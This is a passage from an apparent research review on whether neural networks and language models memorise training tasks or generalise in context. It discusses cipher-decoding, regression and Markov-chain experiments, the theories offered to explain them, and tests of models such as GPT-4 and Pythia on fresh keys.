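Korrapati and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the last row. Memorisation is least likely in this case because no key repeats and the list would not fit in the network. With up to 10,000 keys, the list would fit easily under any of the estimates.

The most useful measurement would be accuracy on letters that the prompt has not yet shown, in messages of random letters. Suppose a model has stored 1,000 keys and the prompt has revealed three different letters. If the message uses one of the stored keys, the model can usually identify it and decrypt any of the other 23 letters. Without stored keys, it can only guess at a new letter, with a one in 23 chance of being right. The generalising predictor is equally accurate on training keys and fresh ones, so higher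 accuracy on training keys would be evidence of stored keys.

Beating the memorising predictor on fresh keys would be weaker evidence against memorisation here than in regression, because even the lookup decoder beats it once the prompt has contradicted every stored key. The results on training keys matter more, since a model could rely on its list of stored keys and switch to copying whenever none of them fits the prompt.

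With few keys, the model would probably memorise them, because the small training sets led to memorisation in the other studies. Testing it on fresh keys would then show whether it had also learned to copy or gave wrong answers even for letters already in the prompt. If the gap on new letters disappeared at 10,000 keys, the model would have stopped using a list it had room to store. That would be much better evidence than the success with 1.28 million keys. If the gap disappeared only near 100,000 keys, lack of space or lack of repetition could explain it.

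The Vigenère cipher would give an even clearer result. With a fresh 32-letter key and random messages, no method can decrypt the first 32 letters with better than one-in-26 accuracy. A model that had stored 1,000 training keys could usually identify one of them after three letters and decrypt the fourth.

The other studies suggest some precautions. Because Kirsch and colleagues' results fell into two clusters, each value of *M* needs several runs with different random seeds. They also found that, with many tasks, the loss can stay almost level for tens of thousands of steps before it drops, so a run of 20,000 steps might end too early. A model stuck at that stage would fail on both training keys and fresh keys, whereas a memoriser would fail only on fresh keys. Since He and colleagues' six-layer model generalised only for a time, the tests should be repeated throughout training. Doubling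 the number of prompts for each key, as Raventós and colleagues did, would show whether more training on the same keys widens or closes the gap between training keys and fresh keys.

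## Why counting tasks is not enough

Two training sets with the same number of tasks can produce different models if one set covers a wider range. A model trained on a single set can also generalise after 50,000 steps but memorise after 500,000. A threshold such as "16,000 vectors" or "1,500 ciphers" therefore holds only for a particular range of tasks and length of training. Researchers disagree about why networks switch between generalising and memorising.

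### How much of the task space training covers

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the range of linear regression tasks used in training. Each task was a vector of ten numbers with length 1, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained each model only on vectors within a certain angle of one chosen point on the sphere. An angle of 15° gives a small cap, 90° gives half the sphere and 180° gives all of it. In the main experiment every prompt had a new vector, so no model could benefit from storing a list of vectors.

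They then tested the models on vectors in narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole. Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new vectors inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even on vectors almost opposite the pole. When the outputs contained noise, the threshold was about 135°.

The change came at about 120° in both three and ten dimensions, although a 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, where most of the surface lies near the equator. The share of the surface covered therefore cannot determine where the change happens. Networks with two, three and ten layers also changed at that angle. By contrast, the number of training vectors that Raventós and colleagues' model needed roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled.

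The best possible predictor for a cap relies on the vector lying inside it, so for a vector on the far side of the sphere, its estimate can be no better than the nearest vector in the cap. Models trained on caps of 45° or more did better than this, so they had not fully adapted to their training range. Adapting does help when the prompt contains only a few examples. In that case, models trained on narrow caps were more accurate than least squares on vectors from the cap, because training had already narrowed down where the vector could be.

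To compare range with number, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models, each on a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 vectors from caps of different widths. There were three outcomes:

- With too few vectors, the models failed on new vectors even inside the cap.
- With many vectors from a narrow cap, they succeeded on new vectors inside the cap and failed on the opposite side of the sphere.
- With many vectors from a wide cap, they succeeded everywhere.

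Success depended on both quantities, since the boundary of the third group ran diagonally across the chart of angle against number. An evaluator who tests only with new tasks from the training range cannot tell the second outcome from the third.

### Success that later disappears

Several of the models in the previous section did well on new tasks for a while and then got worse, which researchers call transience. It can't be detected from the training loss, which keeps falling as the model memorises. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss fell at task diversities of both 10 and 100, but the test loss rose at 10 and fell steadily at 100.

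In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy followed the whole process in a two-layer transformer. They drew *K* ten-state Markov chains before training and generated new sequences from them throughout training. Like the four predictors mentioned earlier, the network could count single states or pairs of neighbouring states. It could then predict directly from the counts or use them to identify which training chain produced the sequence.

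Which of these the network used depended on both the number of chains and the length of training:

| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Counts single states, then identifies the training chain, at first from single states and later from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counts single states, then counts pairs, then identifies the training chain |
| More than about 7,000 | Counts single states, then counts pairs and continues to do so |

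Counting pairs works on any chain, so the middle row describes transience.

The lower threshold depends on which method the network learns first. Memorising takes longer with more chains, but learning to count pairs takes about the same time however many there are. To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed down the learning of pair counting without changing the network's design, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving part of the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, the threshold rose about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random starting weights. Some learned to count pairs early, but others still had not after 50,000 steps.

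Lack of space cannot explain the lower threshold. The network has about 91,000 weights, and at 3.6 bits per weight it could store 94 chains using almost 40 bits for each probability. With 7,000 chains it would have only half a bit per probability, so lack of space is a plausible cause of the upper threshold. Gibson and colleagues traced the upper threshold mainly to the part of the network that turns a chain's identity into predictions. In a simplified model, removing one layer from this part lowered the threshold tenfold.

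The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long pair counting lasted before memorisation replaced it, and fitted a curve to the results. On this curve, the time becomes infinite at a threshold of about 7,000 chains, and roughly quadruples each time the distance to that threshold halves. A second method, based on the share of chains that the network memorised, put the threshold at about 5,000.

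### Two kinds of circuit

The network counted pairs with an induction head much like the one that copies letters in a cipher prompt, except that this one averages over all the earlier matches. If the current state is A, and earlier in the sequence B followed A three times and C followed it once, the head gives B a probability of about three quarters.

The memorising network used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It works in three steps:

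1. The first layer makes a record of each pair of neighbouring states.
2. The attention in the second layer spreads evenly over the sequence and averages these records into a single list of numbers, the task vector.
3. The last part of the network combines the task vector with the current state and gives the probabilities for the next one.

To check this description, the researchers ran the network on a sequence from one chain but replaced the task vector with one from a second chain. The network then predicted the next state using the second chain's probabilities.

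Like an induction head, a task recognition head can generalise, so the type of circuit does not show whether a network has generalised or memorised. Gibson and colleagues built a small network that had only the task recognition circuit and trained it on more and more chains. Once the task vector could hold about 100 numbers, enough for every pair of ten states, the network learned to predict new chains almost as well as possible. They also trained a transformer whose second attention layer had to spread its attention evenly, so that it could not form an induction head, and it could also either memorise or generalise.

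Even a correct diagram of the circuit may not show whether a task vector holds the identity of a stored chain or the frequencies of pairs in the current sequence. To test this, Gibson and colleagues trained simple decoders to read both kinds of information from the task vectors of memorising networks, and found that the vectors mainly encoded the chain's identity. A cipher model that compressed the letter pairs into one vector could present the same difficulty, because that vector might identify a key on a stored list or contain the part of the key that the prompt had revealed.

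### A race between two ways of learning

The idea that speed decides the outcome comes from *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, an earlier study in which Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on a simpler problem. Before training, they made *K* random items and labelled each +1 or −1. A prompt showed 100 items with their labels and then repeated one of them without its label. The network could either recall the label from its weights or copy it from the prompt.

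The network learned to recall when it had far fewer than 10,000 items and to copy when it had far more. To test whether this was because it ran out of room for the labels, Nguyen and Reddy trained the label-storing part on its own. That part could memorise as many as 50,000 items, about five times the number at which the full network switched to copying.

They explain the switch by the fact that recall and copying both reduce the same training loss. Early in training, neither method works well, and both improve independently. Once one of them predicts most labels correctly, little error remains to train the other. If recall reaches that point first, copying may never develop.

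In separate measurements, the time needed to memorise *K* items grew in proportion to about *K* to the power 0.7. In their theory, the time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to *N*, the number of items in the prompt. The switch should come where the two times are equal, which gives a threshold of

$$K^*\propto N^{1/0.7}\approx N^{1.43}.$$

Doubling the length of the prompt should therefore multiply the threshold by about 2.7. When Nguyen and Reddy trained the full transformer with different prompt lengths, they measured an exponent of 1.41. This strongly supports the theory, because they had obtained the predicted exponent without using those results.

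In this account, transience also requires weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights of the copying circuit. After the network learns to copy, it continues to memorise labels very slowly. Once it has memorised enough of them, copying no longer reduces the loss by enough to offset the weight decay, and the copying circuit fades. In the experiments, this happened when weight decay was stronger on the attention layer than on the rest of the network. Nguyen and Reddy accept that limited capacity could still matter in other networks.

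### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the same changes without reference to circuits. They treat training as a gradual accumulation of evidence for one of the two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it contains every training task. Let *t* be the number of training steps, Δ*L* the amount by which the memorising predictor's training loss is lower, and Δ*C* a measure of how much more complex it is. The balance between them is

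$$\eta=\gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C,$$

where γ and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. When η is negative, the network's output should be closer to the generalising predictor, and when η is positive, closer to the memorising one.

At the start of training the first term is small, so the simpler predictor has the advantage. The first term then grows until memorising takes over. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

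$$t^*=\left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Adding tasks delays the switch because a longer list is more complex and usually improves the fit by less. If α were 0.5, doubling Δ*C* would make the wait four times as long, even if Δ*L* stayed the same. When there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers, Δ*L* approaches zero and the wait approaches infinity.

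To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor and measured the size of the result. They then fitted three constants to the outputs of trained transformers, including one that controls how strongly complexity counts. The formula predicted the outputs very well, including outputs from runs they had not used for fitting. As expected, the time to transience grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches they observed came later than the formula predicted. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

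A formula that closely fits a network's outputs summarises its behaviour well, but the fit is weaker evidence about what causes that behaviour. A network could follow the same curve because complex solutions take longer to learn, as Nguyen and Reddy's theory would also predict.

### Generalisation as unfinished memorisation

Turnbull and Simon go further and argue that the generalising solution is a rough version of the memorising one. They study linear regression with a fixed set of training vectors, the problem that Raventós and colleagues introduced. Most of their theory concerns kernel machines, which compute fixed features of the input and learn only how much weight to give each one. Their argument runs as follows:

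1. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so with enough data a sufficiently flexible learner will approach it.
2. The memorising predictor is a complicated function of the numbers in the prompt, but it can be written as a sum of simple terms and increasingly complex ones. The degree of a term is how many of these numbers it multiplies together.
3. A kernel machine learns the low-degree terms first.
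4. The first term depends only on the average of the training vectors. The next important one, of degree three, uses the examples in the prompt to estimate the current vector.
5. Terms of higher degree depend on finer details of the training set, and these pull the estimate towards the stored vectors.
6. Ridge regression, the generalising predictor, is approximately the same as the memorising predictor without these higher terms.
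7. A learner therefore passes close to the generalising solution on its way to the memorising one.

The degree-three term is simple enough to calculate by hand. If the training vectors average zero, and the inputs have *d* entries of variance 1/*d*, its estimate from *L* examples is

$$\hat w=\frac{d}{L+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L}y_i x_i.$$

Multiplying each output by its input works because *y* equals *w*·*x*, apart from noise, and the product (*w*·*x*)*x* averages *w*/*d* over random inputs. The estimate is therefore *L*/(*L* + *d* + 1) times the true vector on average. The formula doesn't depend on any particular training vector, so it works equally well on new ones.

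The higher terms come from statistics called cumulants. The first two describe the average of the training vectors and their spread in each direction. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth, often called kurtosis, measures how common extreme values are compared with a normal distribution. All cumulants beyond the second are zero for a normal distribution, but a finite sample from one nearly always has nonzero ones by chance, and these tend to be larger in smaller samples. According to Turnbull and Simon, adding training tasks helps because it shrinks these chance cumulants.

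If Turnbull and Simon are right, a handful of carefully chosen tasks should be enough. They tested this with four vectors in three dimensions, chosen to have an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. Four vectors with these properties always point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, for example (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). They trained only the final weights of a network with frozen random features. After about a million prompts, the network began to learn the degree-three term, and it later predicted new vectors almost perfectly. It still showed no sign of memorising the four vectors after more than 800 million prompts.

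This is a striking result, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Each prompt had 96 examples, enough for the degree-three estimate to recover 96% of the true vector on average. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, as in the transformer experiments, the same estimate would recover only 64%. The network also learned complicated functions much more slowly than a transformer does. Turnbull and Simon report a single run, and they expect that the network would eventually memorise.

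Their transformer test is more relevant to the dispute. They trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 vectors, each adjusted to have zero mean and equal spread in all directions. One set was otherwise random. The other two consisted of pairs of opposite vectors, which removes skew. They reduced the kurtosis to 30% of its original value in one of these two sets and removed almost all of it in the other.

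All the transformers first approached ridge regression. The one trained on the random set then started to memorise, and the one trained on the set with reduced kurtosis did so later. The one trained on the set with almost no kurtosis was still generalising when training ended after 300,000 steps. Every set had 256 vectors, so the number of tasks cannot explain the difference.

The comparison between the random set and the others is partly confounded, because the paired sets also lack lopsidedness. The comparison between the two paired sets is better, although the procedure for making them also reduced some sixth-order statistics. Both differences are consistent with the theory that all such statistics help a network to memorise.

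Kernel machines may be a poor guide to transformers in other respects. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel machine with a learner that can adapt its features. Training on more tasks narrowed the accuracy gap between training tasks and new ones for both. The kernel machine became less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature-adapting learner mainly improved on new ones. A network that adapts its features may therefore be able to generalise without giving up much of what it has memorised.

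### Where the explanations conflict

The three accounts recommend different ways to delay memorisation.

| Account | Why memorisation takes over | How to delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | Stored answers make copying unnecessary | Make storage slower or copying faster to learn |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | The better fit outweighs the extra complexity | Use more tasks or a narrower network |
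| Turnbull and Simon | The network learns the finer statistics of the training set | Choose tasks with few accidental statistics |

Turnbull and Simon's 256-vector test is hard to explain with the complexity-based account. A set of opposite pairs has a shorter description than a random set, because half of the vectors determine the rest. If the improvement in fit is about the same for both, the formula predicts that a network will memorise the paired sets sooner, but the transformers memorised them later. Wurgaft and colleagues could reply that a short description is not always easy for a transformer to use, and they list their simple measure of complexity as a limitation.

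The account based on speed might still hold under the same test, because a set with no kurtosis may take longer to memorise. It would help to measure how quickly a network can learn each set when it is given the vector's position on the list and so doesn't have to infer it from examples. If all three sets took equally long, the statistics would have to matter in some other way.

Turnbull and Simon also show that transience does not require two competing circuits, because their networks with frozen features generalised first and memorised later. However, Gibson and colleagues moved the threshold by slowing down one circuit while leaving the training data unchanged, which an explanation based only on task statistics would not predict. The two studies used different tasks and networks, so both could be right about their own case.

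Researchers also disagree about what happens with very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that, above their threshold, further training brought the network closer to the generalising predictor. In the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards the memorising predictor even with many tasks. Gibson and colleagues' curve implies that memorisation never takes over above 7,000 chains. These claims are hard to test against one another because an experiment can't distinguish a switch to memorisation that never happens from one that would happen after the experiment ends.

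The disagreement about capacity is smaller than it first appears. Nguyen and Reddy showed that their network switched to copying long before it reached its capacity. Gibson and colleagues agree about the lower threshold. They propose a capacity limit only for the upper threshold, where a network that has already learned to generalise would otherwise go on to memorise.

### New keys from a restricted family

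Every training prompt for Korrapati and colleagues' cipher model had a new key, so all three accounts predict that the model will not gradually switch to using a memorised list of training keys. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, memorising earlier keys would not improve the fit, however long training lasted. In Turnbull and Simon's theory, the model would have no fixed set of keys whose accidental statistics it could learn.

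But a model can still specialise in the family its keys come from. Suppose an experimenter trained a model only on substitution keys that leave at least 13 of the 26 letters unchanged. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ such keys, so 1.28 million prompts would almost certainly contain no repeated keys. The model could learn to guess that any letter the prompt had not yet shown stood for itself. With random messages, this guess would be right about half the time at the start of a prompt. On keys drawn from all 26! possible keys, it would be right only one time in 26, no better than chance.

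Such a model would pass every test with fresh keys from its own family. Outside the family it could still copy letters already in the prompt, so its accuracy would recover as the prompt grew. This resembles Goddard and colleagues' result with narrow caps, where knowing the range of tasks helped most when there were few examples.

The 32-letter Vigenère model's failure on 20-letter keys was more serious, since longer prompts did not help. If the model does look back exactly 32 places, learning to search for the key length would not have lowered its training loss. In Goddard and colleagues' noiseless regression problem, by contrast, least squares is exact both inside and outside the cap once the prompt has ten examples, so the narrow family did not make the general method less accurate.

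This difference makes it risky to apply a figure such as 120° to ciphers. It would be better to vary the range of key lengths used in training and test on lengths inside and outside it. For example, one model could train on lengths 28 to 32 and another on lengths 8 to 32, with the same number of prompts. Both could then be tested on length 20, which is only in the second model's range, and length 40, which is outside both ranges. This would separate success within the training range from success beyond it.

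Training time would matter even with no keys to memorise. When Gibson and colleagues trained a simplified transformer on an unlimited supply of Markov chains, the model counted single states for a long time before abruptly learning to count pairs. The cipher model trained on keys of 4 to 32 letters may have been at a similar stage when its accuracy levelled off. If so, the longer training that Korrapati and colleagues suggest would help.

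## Language models whose training data cannot be checked

The researchers who trained small networks on ciphers or regression chose the training tasks themselves, so they could list the keys or at least calculate the chance of a repeat. Companies usually train large language models on trillions of words of web text and keep the training set secret. An outside researcher cannot compare test keys with training keys, repeat the training with fewer keys or train a second network on a control task.

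The researcher can still create a fresh key by drawing one at random after training has ended. If the web text contained a trillion messages, each under its own random substitution key, a new random key would have about a one in 400 trillion chance of matching one of those keys. This calculation needs only a rough upper limit on the size of the training set. The key must be drawn at random because people may well have posted messages under keys that are easy to think of, such as the alphabet in reverse.

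### The 25 shift ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. All 25 possible shifts occur online, so none can be fresh. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted how often each appears in the web corpus C4. Shift 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers, was about 60 times as common as shift 2 and over 100 times as common as shift 12. Shifts 1 and 3 came next, mostly from texts that explain ciphers. If every shift except 13 were as rare as shift 2, the effective size of this key distribution would be about two.

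The uneven frequencies make it possible to test whether a model applies a general method or recalls stored letter tables. Moving each letter back the stated number of places works for every shift, so a model that does this should do about equally well on neighbouring shifts, while a model that has only stored the tables for familiar shifts should fail on the rest.

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences under each shift. Every prompt named the shift and included an example, so the model did not have to find the key.

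| Shift | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | about 50% |
| Any other | under 3% |

Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 failed at shift 2 but did well at 1 and 3. Frequency explains most of the pattern, but not why the model did worse at 13 than at 1 or 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents than C4 does.

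GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence. The researchers made unlikely sentences by replacing some of the words and then shuffling them, which produced strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" At shift 13, accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones.

The likelihood of the sentence should not matter, because each ciphertext has only one correct decryption. McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes's rule:

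$$P(\text{message}\mid\text{ciphertext})\propto P(\text{ciphertext}\mid\text{message})\,P(\text{message}).$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every message but one, so the second factor makes no difference. If a model's estimate of the first factor is imprecise, several messages remain possible and the model tends to choose the most likely one. So message statistics, which helped the small cipher model guess new letters, can also lead a model to a wrong answer.

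*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answered "ranker zlmqwe" when given "udnler coptzh" and a shift of 3. The second word is correct, but the model replaced the first, the nonsense word "rakibo", with an English word.

### Two routes to the same answer

GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers much more accurately when it wrote out the steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked it to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. Its accuracy averaged 32% over all 25 shifts, whereas without the steps it was zero for most shifts.

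Accuracy depended partly on how far the letters had to move. It fell as the shift rose towards 12 and recovered towards 25, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. Shift 13 requires the most steps in either direction, yet accuracy jumped there, which Prabhakar and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

The written steps provide more direct evidence, because GPT-4 sometimes made a mistake in them but still gave the correct final answer. The table compares shift 13 with shift 4, using 100 words for each row.

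| Words | Shift | Words with wrong steps | Of these, correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 4 | 74 | 34 (46%) |
| Common words | 13 | 84 | 55 (65%) |
| Nonsense words | 4 | 79 | 1 (1%) |
| Nonsense words | 13 | 84 | 19 (23%) |

A model can repair a common word by guessing it, but it can't do this with a string such as "xcbrouw". The 19 recoveries at shift 13 therefore suggest that the model can also reach the answer without relying on the written steps. Prabhakar and colleagues propose that it had memorised how to go straight from the ciphertext to the answer at shift 13.

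GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. It seems to have had both a general but error-prone method and a memorised shortcut for at least one shift.

### Reasoning models on the same test

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% on the most likely sentences to 47% on the least likely. It did about equally well at shifts 12 and 13 on likely sentences, but better at 13 on less likely ones.

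The model also used far more tokens at shift 12 than at shift 13, even where its accuracy was almost the same. A test that measured only accuracy on ordinary sentences would not have shown the advantage of the familiar shift.

Later studies suggest that reasoning models often used the right method for a cipher but made mistakes in applying it. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models on several classical ciphers, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 often gave answers that were close to the plaintext but not identical to it. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) gave models better instructions for shift ciphers. Among ordinary language models, the gains were largest at uncommon shifts, possibly because the new instructions explained how to wrap around at the ends of the alphabet. The instructions also helped weaker reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on its low setting.

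Familiar shifts can still influence a model when the prompt does not name the cipher. In an informal test by Invent with Python (2026), a DeepSeek model received a message encrypted with shift 13 and no explanation. It guessed that the cipher might be ROT13, the usual name for shift 13, tried that first and read the message. Trying shift 13 first is sensible because it is the most likely shift online, and is a fault only when the prompt specifies another shift.

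Newer models have overtaken the ones these results describe. A model that can write and run a short program should also handle every shift equally well.

### Reversible and irreversible substitutions

Fang and colleagues ran a test with fresh keys by applying random word substitutions to standard language tasks, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative. The cipher might change "love" to "today" wherever it occurs, but leave the labels, punctuation and many other words alone. The model gets, for example, 20 labelled reviews and then has to label another. Where possible, the researchers chose examples containing the words they had replaced in the final review.

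A good score on this task would not by itself show learning, because the unchanged words may reveal the answer. The irreversible control therefore gives every occurrence of a replaced word a new random substitute. "Love" might become "today" in one review and "river" in the next. The reversible and irreversible versions have the same unchanged words, labels and layout, so anything the model can infer from these alone should help equally in both. Only the reversible version lets the model learn that "today" tends to appear in positive reviews, so the difference in accuracy measures the benefit of a consistent mapping.

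The table shows how much higher accuracy was on the reversible version, in percentage points, with 20 examples in each prompt. SST-2 and Amazon are sets of reviews. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the best of four endings to a passage, and in WinoGrande, it chooses which of two things a pronoun refers to.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
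| Amazon | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| HellaSwag | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The average difference is 3.3 points, and 13 of the 16 are positive. If the models are learning the mapping from the examples, more examples should increase the difference. For Llama on the Amazon reviews, it grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50. It did not grow on HellaSwag or WinoGrande. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was more accurate on both kinds of cipher, but the difference between the two ciphers was about the same.

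A small difference does not mean that a model learned little. Fang and colleagues point out that the substitutions make the tasks much harder. The difference also depends on how much room a model has to improve. On the Amazon reviews, Llama gained 7.6 points and Gemma only 4.2, but Gemma already made far fewer errors on the irreversible version, and both models made about 22% fewer errors when the mapping was consistent. OLMo had little chance to show learning on HellaSwag, because its accuracy was about 26% on both versions and guessing gives 25%. For WinoGrande, the researchers replaced only a tenth of the vocabulary, so a consistent mapping could restore little.

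A clear difference also does not show that a model has decoded the words. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, a model can label a review using only the fact that "today" usually appears in positive ones. Such a model is learning from the prompt, but not necessarily learning that "today" stands for "love".

The irreversible version also removes repetition within each text. If a passage mentions a school twice, the reversible cipher uses the same substitute both times, which could make the passage easier to follow even without examples. A third version could use a new reversible mapping for each example, which would keep the repetition within each text but prevent the model from carrying the mapping over from one example to the next. Comparing this version with the original reversible cipher would better measure learning from the examples.

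Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of decoding inside Llama by checking which words its intermediate layers ranked highest just before each replaced word. As a reversible substitution recurred, the deeper layers began to rank the substitute above the original word. With the irreversible cipher, they ranked neither word clearly higher. This is consistent with decoding, but the substitutes also occurred much more often in the reversible prompts, so the model might have ranked them higher because they had just appeared many times. Checking whether the substitutes also rose in rank where they did not belong would help to separate the two explanations.

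### Enciphered languages

In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) used ciphers to create languages that a model could not have seen before. They scrambled the letters of ten existing languages and gave each result an invented name. French became "Gerestal", in which *Ceci est une phrase d'exemple* is written *Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ h'âjâxnrâ*. The prompts present Gerestal as a newly discovered language and supply dictionary entries, sample translations and notes on grammar.

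The researchers shuffled vowels and consonants separately so the words would look natural. For a 26-letter alphabet with five vowels, this reduces the number of keys from 26! to 5! × 21!, or about 6 × 10²¹, which is still more than enough to make a random key fresh.

A fresh cipher would not help if the model could break it and then translate from French, which it had learned in training. To check this, Bafna and colleagues gave 150 texts in five of the languages to GPT-5.1 and told it to identify the language, work out the cipher, decipher the text and translate it into English. For four of the languages, it consistently answered that the original was English. Its deciphered texts had almost nothing in common with the originals. The table gives the average chrF score of the English translations. chrF runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares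 with a correct one.

| What GPT-5.1 received | chrF |
|---|---|
| The original text | 61 |
| Enciphered text with the language materials | 42 |
| The same, with instructions to decipher first | 36 |
| Enciphered text alone | 26 |
| Enciphered text alone, with instructions to decipher first | 23 |

If GPT-5.1 had been able to undo the cipher, the instructions to do so should have brought its score close to 61, but they lowered it. Since the model failed to decipher the texts even when told how, it is unlikely to have done so unprompted. The rise from 26 to 42 must therefore have come mainly from the language materials.

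This result applies to one model and one kind of prompt, and it does not show that the cipher is secure. Shen and Smith's much smaller network solved short English cryptograms with an error rate of about 1%, and Bafna and colleagues accept that a language model with the right training or instructions might succeed too. Anyone using the method with a newer model should repeat the check. They should also draw new keys, because the researchers used only one key per language and have published their code and the models' outputs, which could end up in later training data.

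The materials also made the task easier for the model. Bafna and colleagues compared it with a simple program that replaces each word with its dictionary equivalent, much as the lookup decoder replaces letters. GPT-5.1 was not much better than this program on measures of meaning when translating from English into the enciphered languages. The prompts also named the language family. For enciphered Spanish, this meant the model could use Romance grammar it had learned in training.

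### Copying random tokens

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, for which copies from many stages of training are available. Pythia's training data is public, but Niu and colleagues argue that it is too large to rule out every overlap with a test. In most of their tests, they therefore used prompts made of random tokens instead of natural language.

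In the simplest task, the model is given a random sequence followed by a target token, then some unrelated tokens, then the first sequence again, and must output the target. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters was right between 93% and 100% of the time. The model with 160 million parameters was right 45% to 60% of the time, and smaller ones almost always failed. Memorised text cannot explain the larger models' success, because random sequences of this length are almost certain to be absent from the training data.

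Small changes to the task made it much harder, even for the largest model.

| Task for the 12-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the token after a repeated ten-token sequence | 99.9% |
| The same, with five different random tokens inserted each time | 84.4% |
| The same, with ten inserted | 70.7% |
| Give the first of four words, as in the examples | 77.8% |
| Give the second | 22.4% |
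| Give the third | 29.7% |
| Give the last | 90.1% |

Choosing one of the four words at random would be right 25% of the time. The model had therefore learned from the examples to pick out the first or last word, but not one in the middle.

Copying was also less accurate with rare tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated how common each token was from its place in the model's vocabulary list, because the method that builds the list tends to add common tokens first. In the larger models, the correlation between a token's place in the list and copying accuracy was about −0.7.

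Too little training could have caused this, so they repeated the test on copies of the models saved earlier in training. The gap between common and rare tokens was widest around step 1,000, when the models first learned to copy. It then narrowed until about step 20,000 and stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 143,000. The gap was similar in models of different sizes.

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but falls short of a symbolic algorithm, meaning a procedure that works the same way whatever symbols it receives. The results with random tokens strongly support the claim that it goes beyond memorisation. Whether it falls short of an algorithm depends more on what counts as one. A network could use the same copying procedure for every token but make more mistakes with rare ones because it had learned less precise representations of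 them. Examining the attention heads could help show whether this happens. If they attended to the right place in the prompt even when the answer was wrong, the search would be general and the error would arise elsewhere.

The failure with middle words is harder to explain this way, because those tests used common words. A general rule for picking the word at a given position should work for the second word as well as the last.

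### What a random key leaves familiar

Even when the key is random, the messages, the layout and the task itself may still be familiar.

In several of these experiments, the messages themselves may have been in the training data. McCoy and colleagues took their ordinary sentences from an online news site. GPT-4 might have recognised a sentence after decoding a few words if its training data included the articles. This probably does not fully explain its preference for likely answers, because Prabhakar and colleagues found the same preference with single words.

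Familiar messages could also affect Fang and colleagues' comparison. The SST-2 reviews have been public since 2013, so a model might recognise a review from its unchanged words and recall the original text. Recalling only the label would help equally with both ciphers. But if the model recalled the missing words, it would have matching plaintext and ciphertext, as in a known-plaintext attack, and could use the mapping to decode other reviews, though only in the reversible version. The difference between the two versions would still show that the model had used the mapping in the prompt, although part of its success would depend on memorised text.

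The layout and task may be familiar too. Web pages contain many glossaries and lists of paired words, and ordinary text gives models plenty of practice at copying. Succeeding with a new key is still not memorisation, just as it is not for Korrapati and colleagues' model, which practised on 1.28 million cipher prompts. But the experiments are better evidence of learning new keys than of learning new tasks. Fang and colleagues' results support the claim that models can use a new vocabulary in a task they may already know, which is narrower than their conclusion that language models can learn novel tasks outside their training data.

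Changing one feature at a time would show how much each kind of familiarity matters.

| What may be familiar | How to make it less so |
|---|---|
| The key | Draw a new one at random for each test |
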